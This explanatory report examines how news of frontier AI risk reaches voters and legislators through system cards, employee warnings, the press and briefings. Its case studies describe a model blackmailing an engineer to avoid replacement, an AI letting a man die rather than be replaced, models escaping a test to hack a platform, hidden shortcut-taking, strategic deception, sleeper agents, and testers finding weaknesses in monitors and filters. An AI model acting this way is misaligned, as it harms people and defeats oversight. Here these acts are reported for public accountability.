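# How the public learns about AI risk, and what this means for democratic oversight

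## How news of advanced AI reaches the public and legislators

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A few companies, known in the field as labs, build these systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Voters and legislators cannot see what happens inside a lab, so they depend on what the company publishes, what its employees post or leak, and what journalists report, largely from those two sources. Democratic oversight, meaning the ability of voters and their representatives to learn what labs do, question them and impose rules, depends on this information.

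### What only a lab knows

A lab has already trained and tested a new model, and usually started using it, before the public hears its name. According to a September 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios, the big labs use unreleased models weeks before anyone outside sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance.

Labs use some models inside the company before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the internal version can differ from the one customers get. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. They may also let it do things no customer's chatbot can, such as read the company's private code or start training other models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of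 the company's internal code and that its Claude model actively helps design the next Claude. So a model that nobody outside the company has seen can already be helping to develop the one the public will see next year.

The best starting point for an inventory of what a lab knows is a list of what it could report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, provide one in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. It covers current and planned training runs, including their methods, data and compute (the amount of calculation they use). It also covers safety test results, any sign that a model can deceive people or help build weapons, and incidents, including near misses. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would add the share of its computing power that a lab uses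 to run its internal models. A model can do more when it gets more computation per task, so an outsider who knows only how a lab trained it may underestimate it.

Labs have some legitimate reasons for withholding information. Charnock and colleagues concede that competitors can learn of a new training run from published figures long before release, and that a detailed account of safeguards can help someone evade them.

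Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party knows much more than those who must judge or regulate it. George Akerlof's classic example, from 1970, is the used-car seller who knows the car's faults. A car buyer can hire a mechanic, and users, academics, rival companies and reporters can similarly try a released AI model and complain about its problems. They can't do this with a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circular problem, in which a regulator needs information to know what to ask for, but only a regulator's demand would produce that information. They contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drugs, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

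The early drafts of the European Union's AI Act are not a very good example of the harm the asymmetry has done. Kolt and colleagues cite them because they did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which today's chatbots run. But OpenAI had publicly described its GPT-3 model in 2020, and the European Commission did not publish its first draft until April 2021, so the drafters could have read about the technology. They did not think it important enough to write rules for, and more disclosure would not obviously have changed that.

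### Routes from the lab to a legislator

Suppose testers at a lab find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. A member of Congress might hear of it in roughly five ways.

A lab may announce an advance itself, in a blog post or in a system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Management decides what to include. The lab normally publishes when it releases the model, and by then staff may have used it for weeks. Publication can come sooner. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model, and disclosed a leap in its hacking ability, before releasing it. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a released model but not on an internal version, and they have no way of knowing if the lab left out a test it ran. The announcement also reaches a distrustful public. Quinnipiac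 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, found that 24% of American adults had "a lot" of or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had "not so much" or none.

An employee can also go public without asking anyone, at a time of their own choosing, even before any release. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the frontier labs on the social platform X of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the post at over 110 million views the next day, and a later Axios column put it at 142 million. (X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that read it.) By the afternoon after the post, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, had both expressed alarm.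 This is the fastest route, but readers could check very little beyond whether Coxon had worked where he said he had. The nearest thing to verification came from a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic and publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity. His agreement supported Coxon's judgment and came from someone with similar access, but it gave outsiders nothing to test.

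When news comes through the press, editors decide whether to run a story, when to run it and what goes in the first paragraph. *Fortune*'s website carried an Associated Press report on Coxon's resignation two days after the post (Huamani, 2026). Reporters are especially useful when an employee leaks material anonymously, because they can confirm that a person held a job, ask the company to respond and look for a second source or a document. However, they cannot run an unreleased model. Coverage also depends on what reporters think is news. Axios reporters wrote that numerous people, including Amodei, had been giving them warnings like Coxon's for years.

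In private briefings, a lab can choose when to share information and whether to tell a senator, an agency or an outside testing group, usually on terms of confidentiality. Legislators can also press for briefings. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged to convene senators the following week for a briefing on AI's dangers. Those given access to a lab's systems as well as a briefing are best placed to verify its claims. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. With Anthropic's agreement, he spent three weeks attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to give British and American government testers unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and the testers found ways around them.

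Labs also file formal reports with government agencies, on subjects and deadlines set by statute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a lab to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days and to send regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The lab writes these reports itself. By Kwon and Casper's reading, the state receives confidential summaries without the test data behind them, and the law gives it no independent way to verify them. A legislator, let alone a voter, may never see the reports.

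Whichever route the hacking result takes, somebody inside the lab has to observe it and decide to pass it on. The routes that allow the most checking also tend to reach the fewest people. Rein could examine a working security system, while Coxon's millions of readers had nothing to check. Current reform proposals mostly accept this division. Charnock and colleagues want short public summaries, with the sensitive detail going to regulators and auditors. Kolt and colleagues list governments, other developers and independent experts as recipients, but not the general public. There are good security reasons for restricting access this way, but voters would still have to rely on somebody else's account.

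### Agenda-setting, framing and salience

Information that reaches the public may still have no political effect, because people can attend to only a few issues at a time. Communication researchers use the word "salience" for how important people find an issue compared with others. Salience is distinct from what people believe about the issue, so someone who is convinced that AI is dangerous can still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

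Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people and officials think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they considered the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the answers with the space and time that local and national media had given each issue. The two rankings were almost the same. This match alone doesn't show that coverage influenced voters, since editors also follow their readers' interests. In the 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested for that influence by altering television newscasts, and found that viewers who saw more stories about a problem came to rate it as more important.

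Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message stresses. In the much-cited paper *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993), Robert Entman argues that a frame suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. Axios reported that until September 2026, most of the backlash against AI in American politics concerned lost jobs, faked videos, power bills and data centers. Coxon's post was about human survival. A legislator worried about power bills will look to utility regulators, while one worried about human survival might want to stop the training of certain models.

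### How much people have heard, and from whom

Almost every American adult has now heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the largest recent survey on the subject, asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how much they had heard or read about AI: 48% said "a lot", 48% "a little" and 3% "nothing at all". Only 26% had answered "a lot" in December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, but the figure had reached 47% by June 2025. The comparison with 2026 is slightly inexact because Pew's earlier surveys opened the question with a short description of AI.

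A second survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also finds a plateau. Of 1,320 adults questioned between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 76% said they had heard, read, or seen "a moderate amount" or more about AI, compared with 78% of 1,330 adults in February and March, a difference well within the margin of error. The share was 91% among people who had used AI many times in the past month and 53% among those who had not used it at all. Both surveys predate the September 2026 warnings, so neither can show whether the warnings reached people who had not been paying attention before.

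In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, said of the earlier survey wave that Americans "are paying attention to AI". That attention may not extend to AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and that labs increasingly use for their own research. When Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), fewer than half of one percent named agents, while 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Even familiar facts about chatbots are not universally known. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, and 46.6% agreed with the statement "I have heard people say that AI can 'hallucinate' or make things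 up".

Evidence on where people get their information about AI is more limited. The most direct survey is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A polling firm asked 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 about their sources of information on AI. The top sources were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. The minority who wanted development to continue under current conditions were more likely than others to get information from AI companies. It is hard to see how the institute's stake in the debate would distort a ranking of news sources.

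Pew Research Center's *News Topics* (2026) surveyed 1,031 adults in March 2026 and asked, "What is your main source for information about each of the following topics?" One of the eleven topics was federal regulation of technology and media companies, which is broader than AI but would include AI legislation.

| Main source on federal regulation of technology and media companies | Share of adults |
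|---|---|
| News media | 44% |
| Social media | 19% |
| Government sources | 10% |
| Friends, family or acquaintances | 4% |
| School or formal education | 3% |
| Some other source | 3% |
| Gets no information about this topic | 17% |

More people reported getting no information about technology regulation than about any other topic, although marijuana regulation was close at 15%. Only 14% considered themselves extremely or very informed about technology regulation, the lowest share among the eleven topics.

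The news media's lead here is somewhat at odds with the institute's ranking and with a May 2026 Gallup poll. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that social media was the most common regular source of news in that poll. The questions differ, and the categories overlap, since a newspaper article that someone finds on X could count as news media or social media. Chatbots are still a minor source, with 7% of adults in the Gallup poll relying on AI tools for news a great deal or a fair amount.

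Hardly anyone is likely to read a system card. Most people will hear of its contents, if at all, through a reporter or a social media feed, and observers disagree about whether that is good enough. Some think the labs know their systems best and that what they publish voluntarily gives the public and legislators enough to judge by. Others think that only employees can expose what a company would rather not publish, so they should warn the public directly. Some critics argue that warnings from the industry's executives and staff advertise its products or distract from harms that AI is already doing. Still others want legislators to decide what labs must disclose, rather than leave the choice to companies, employees or editors.

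These views differ on four questions of fact. What do companies leave out of their publications? Which warnings do journalists and social media platforms amplify? Do the warnings change what people believe about AI, or how much they care about it? When the public pays attention, does the law change?

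## The case for relying on what companies publish

AI labs voluntarily publish a great deal about their models, and some people think this is enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this case at a House hearing in June 2025. When Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI model turning on him, Clark told him not to, because the companies "do this safety research and publish it openly" (US Congress, 2025). Clark added that Congress would learn of bad behavior in American models this way, but not of the same behavior in Chinese ones.

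One reason to rely on what companies publish is that only they can run all the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests on several versions saved at different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards. Outsiders usually can't test the earlier versions, and the safeguards on the finished product hide some of what it can do.

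Labs also publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic admitted in the same card that early versions of Opus 4 would readily plan terrorist attacks on request, and that staff had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. The card also included advice from Apollo Research, an outside testing group under contract, not to deploy an early version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that late in its evaluation the company discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training mistake after which a model took more shortcuts without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

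Lawyers treat a statement against the speaker's own interest as more believable than most. For the same reason, when an AI lab admits to a problem with its own system, that is good evidence the problem existed, though it does little to show that the lab had no others. The reasoning is also weaker if, as some critics think, frightening results help to sell the product.

### System cards

System cards grew out of model cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers attach a page or two to each model, describing its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. Google, where several of them worked, has compared model cards to nutrition labels and says they have spread across the industry. OpenAI used the name "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023 because it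 wanted to cover the filters and usage rules around a model as well as the model itself.

The cards have since become very long. Simon Willison wrote in *System Card*, on his programming blog, that the Opus 4 card was 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its predecessor. The Mythos card is about twice as long as the Opus 4 card.

The Opus 4 card opens with a rather vague description of the training data. It then covers tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in, say, a web page. The model resisted 71% of those attacks without extra safeguards and 89% with them. A long chapter covers alignment, here meaning whether the model deceives people, hides its goals or resists human control. Other chapters cover cheating on programming tasks and the possibility that the model has a welfare of its own. The longest chapter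 covers whether the model can help with biological and other weapons, hack computer systems, or do AI research unaided.

The results of that longest chapter feed into the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if it finds them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, but it gave the model stricter safeguards than its predecessor because it could not rule this out. A careful reader can therefore learn what the company decided, much of the evidence behind the decision and some of the doubts about it.

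Companies also correct what they publish. The day after publishing the Mythos card, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos but that came from an older model. It took longer to fix some wrong test figures in the Opus 4 card, which it corrected in September 2025, a month after printing the right ones elsewhere.

### GPT-2 and Mythos

The best-known precedent for holding back a model is GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text in fluent prose. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a paper and a small version of the model, then released larger versions in stages. It released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had been forecasting the danger, outsiders had little except samples of the text to judge the forecast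 by, and many researchers thought the company was exaggerating.

The blog post *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (Kuber, 2026) drew the comparison with GPT-2 two days after Anthropic announced, on April 7, 2026, that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. Anthropic had more evidence to show than OpenAI had with GPT-2. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their software before other models caught up.

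Some of the evidence was specific enough for outsiders to check. One flaw had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had already patched both. For many flaws that were still unpatched, and so not yet safe to reveal, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the details. The hash doesn't help hackers, but once the company reveals the details, anyone can confirm that they match what it had in April.

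The timing was less impressive. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The public first heard of it by accident, 12 days before the announcement. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*) reported that the company had left a draft blog post in an unsecured data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers.

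Comparing the leaked draft with the final announcement offers a small test of the company's candor. The two agree on the main points, that the model was far ahead at hacking and that defenders should get it first. But the draft was written for publication, so it was very unlikely to reveal anything the company wanted to keep secret.

Officials reacted quickly. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks on the day of the announcement to make sure the banks were protecting their systems. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

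Publication probably did little to prompt the American meeting, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that publishing helps outsiders prepare. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with US officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considered the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The Canadian meeting, three days later, is more likely to have been a response to publication. Software companies benefited mainly from having the model. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many partners were using it to write patches and to check new code before release, which they could not have done with only a system card.

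It is also unclear who decided to hold the model back. Bloomberg reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to do so "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the decision as its own, and noted in the card that its safety framework had not required it. Both accounts may be partly true. Someone who read only Anthropic's publications would have learned that the company had held talks with officials, but nothing about an agreement.

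According to Transformer's newsletter *Government control of AI has begun*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more customers, although it had no specific legal authority to block a release. Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. By late May the Commerce Department's AI testing center had signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Later in the year Anthropic released a successor in two versions: Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, without those safeguards.

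### How a blackmail test reached Congress

Dunn's question to Clark is based on three paragraphs in the Opus 4 card. Anthropic's testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs when the emails described a replacement that shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement's values differed.

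The testers built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic wrote that the model strongly preferred ethical means of avoiding replacement, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% figure describes the model's behavior in that scenario and doesn't measure how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic judged such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones.

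Journalists reported on the test almost immediately. On May 23, 2025, Nolan (2025) explained in *Fortune*, in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, that the scenario was fictional and that testers had prompted the model to think about the long term, but the headline mentioned neither. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also mentioned only in the text that the emails were fictional. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* sounds like it describes an incident involving a real employee, though the article reports the 84% figure correctly.

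PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% blackmail figure in the headline and warned in the text that it needed context. The headline also said an independent researcher had found that Claude engages in "strategic deception" more than any other leading model. Apollo made that finding about an early version of Opus 4, which Anthropic then trained further.

At the hearing on June 25, Clark brought up the test himself. He called it "an extreme experimental situation", told the committee that nobody had seen such behavior in the real world, and said that models from every major lab did similar things when tested. He wanted the government to build its own capacity to test for this. He described the engineer as an executive and left out the restriction to two options.

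Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi then asked about a related experiment that Anthropic had published the week before. He said an AI named Alex had chosen to let a man named Kyle die rather than be replaced. Clark spoke of "edge-case scenarios", then answered "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes.

Dunn came last. He attributed the blackmail story to a newsletter and seemed unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He also believed it had resisted being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary", but the card describes no such instructions. He did stress that the episode was an experiment.

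| Where the blackmail test appeared | Presented as a test? | How often? | Only two options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | Yes | 84% in one version, more in another | Yes |
| Nolan's headline | No | No | No |
| Axios' headline | No | No | No |
| The Decoder's headline | No | No | No |
| PC Gamer's headline | Only by the word "rollouts" (test runs) | 84% | No |
| Clark's opening statement | Yes | "In some scenarios" | No |
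| Dunn's question | Yes | No | No |

This story is fairly encouraging for anyone who relies on company publications. A finding that Anthropic could have kept to itself reached a congressional committee in about five weeks, and the members who asked about it knew that it came from an experiment. The serious flaw is that the detail a legislator would most need to decide how much to worry was lost along the way. The press isn't wholly to blame, since Clark was speaking to the committee and could have supplied it.

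Clark's assurance about open publication did not satisfy Dunn either. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark answered that such "sleeper agents" are possible and very hard to find. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic has since announced that it eliminated the blackmail behavior, which it traced to internet text about villainous or self-preserving AIs.

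### Objections, and the labs' replies

Critics of voluntary publication object that a company decides which tests to run and what counts as passing. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that when the company released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its own policy did not require new tests of dangerous capabilities because the model was not different enough from Opus 4, though it ran some automated ones anyway. The release of Opus 4 itself is more troubling. Apollo had advised against deploying an early version. Anthropic attributed the bad results largely to a fault that it later mitigated, and believed from similar tests of its own that the final model behaved about as well as others on the market. It released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Anthropic disclosed this, but readers still had to rely on the company's own account of how the final model behaved.

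The company also chooses the wording of its rules. One threshold in Anthropic's framework concerns significant help to people trying to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In the Mythos card, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" Mythos and many other models already gave such help. It argued that this reading missed the risks the threshold was meant to address, and planned to revise the text. The revision may well be sensible, but a rule constrains a company less if the company can reword it when a model comes close.

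The labs reply that they do bring in outsiders. Anthropic gave Mythos to several external groups for testing, including government organizations, but it chose the groups and folded their results into its own overall judgment. Labs can also defend the timing of their publications by saying that publishing early would help attackers and competitors. With Mythos, this is a persuasive reason to delay the details of unpatched flaws, but a less persuasive one for saying nothing for six weeks about a model that staff were already using.

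Companies sometimes publish a model's safety report, or model card, late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks afterwards. Google said the model was still experimental, although the public could already use it. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who found the report "meager" and "worrisome". PauseAI, a campaign group, argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the company broke promises it had made to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

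In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 that July but didn't publish its system card until August. When a lawyer asked Musk in court in spring 2026 whether he knew what a safety card was, he answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", according to Transformer. California's SB 53 now makes some reporting compulsory, but a voluntary system depends on every lab choosing to take part, including labs whose leaders know little about it.

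Finally, Anthropic's own polling supports the Quinnipiac poll's finding of public distrust. For the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Someone who doesn't trust a company to make these decisions might still believe its test results. Even so, a warning or a reassurance is of limited use if most of the audience distrusts the company that issued it.

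Anthropic agreed with much of the criticism in its response to its own poll. It wrote that the direction of AI "should not be set only by the companies building it", and pointed to its proposals for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or recall dangerous models. Clark had asked Congress for federal testing capacity a year earlier. So Anthropic, the lab whose publications best support relying on what companies publish, doesn't argue that publishing is enough.

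## The case for employees warning the public directly

If a lab leaves something important out of a system card, the employees who worked on the model are the most likely to notice. Some people therefore want current or former employees to warn the public themselves instead of leaving it to the company.

Insiders know things that nobody else does, such as which test results surprised their colleagues. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei called insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models.

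Companies also filter what their staff say. Official statements normally pass through managers, lawyers and press officers, who all have reasons to soften them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If so, someone who reads only official publications will underestimate how worried people at the labs are.

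American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law. Few laws cover the training of AI models, so an employee may believe that their company is about to do something catastrophic but legal. Reporting this to an agency would achieve little if the agency had no power to intervene, and the company might be legally free to fire the employee for it. A public warning could at least lead to new rules.

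### Earlier warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about its dangers. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hinton had believed that AI with general, humanlike abilities was decades away but no longer did. He said that Google had acted responsibly. At 75, with his reputation secure, he could leave with little risk to his career.

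Younger employees had more to lose, as Kelsey Piper showed in Vox in May 2024. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused anyway, expecting his family to lose most of its wealth. After Piper's report, chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Until then, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had no criticisms of the company.

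Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling future AI, left the same month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They wanted labs to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent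 experts, and tolerate open criticism. Their boldest request was that labs not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, which would let an employee decide when confidentiality no longer applied. The signers accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". Gizmodo reported that he meant "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and that he referred readers to a "poly-crisis" in a footnote. His warning seems too general for a legislator to act on.

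### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand lab employees published a joint letter. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The letter doesn't mention the incident.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the labs' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. It warns that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. Companies and countries compete too hard for any of them to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all down together. The signers' one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

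The signers do not say what the tools are. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a collective slowdown would require a way for companies and countries to verify that the others were keeping to the agreement. The signers also do not ask for a slowdown now. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan.

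The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it is an odd example of employees bypassing their employers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the count on the letter's site had reached 1,324 by August 2. It grew little after that, since press reports in September still gave the total as more than 1,300.

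akrolsmir (2026), who published a copy of the first day's list under the letter's own title, counted 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted a rough calculation based on LinkedIn staff numbers, by which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also noticed that xAI was missing. Not all the signers were researchers, as the list includes a recruiter and several salespeople. The senior names are therefore more informative than the total.

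On that first day 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signers, signed anonymously. Some may only have wanted to avoid attention online. Still, if so many employees would not put their names to a mild letter that Amodei had signed, few are likely to sign one that criticizes their employer.

The letter is mild because its organizers wanted many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean the recent hacks or the end of humanity. He suspected that readers would assume the first while many signers meant the second. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so much support. A legislator could learn from the letter that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but not how much danger they think there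 is.

Some signers were more explicit in personal statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because otherwise the public and policymakers would lack the information to make democratic decisions. His statement is striking because his employer holds much of that information.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, signed the July letter. Six weeks later, on September 8, Coxon resigned and published a seven-post thread on X.

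Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build its own successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should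 not be making this decision alone.

The posts mix statements that outsiders could check with statements that nobody could check. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the most dramatic forecast, that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power.

| What Coxon claimed | Kind of claim | How an outsider could check it |
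|---|---|---|
| He did pretraining research at both companies | Fact | Ask the companies or his colleagues |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Fact about beliefs | Ask them, ideally in an anonymous survey |
| Executives are more afraid in private than they sound in the press | Fact about private conversations | Find other people who heard them |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgment | Examine particular decisions, but he named none |
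| AI will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power | Forecast | Test what current models can do, then wait |

Three of his colleagues responded within two days. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

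These replies are good evidence that serious people at Anthropic hold the beliefs Coxon described, but weaker evidence for his timing. Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considers today's models low risk and worries about much more capable successors.

Hubinger's most important statement, as Nolan reported it, was that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and no clear prospect of finding one. As the company's head of alignment science, he is in a good position to know this and has little to gain by admitting it.

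None of the three explicitly backed the charge of irresponsibility, though Benton's "broadly accurate" could cover it. Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Coxon said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. That is a considerably weaker accusation than the one in his posts. All three colleagues worked at Anthropic, so their agreement does little to confirm what he wrote about OpenAI.

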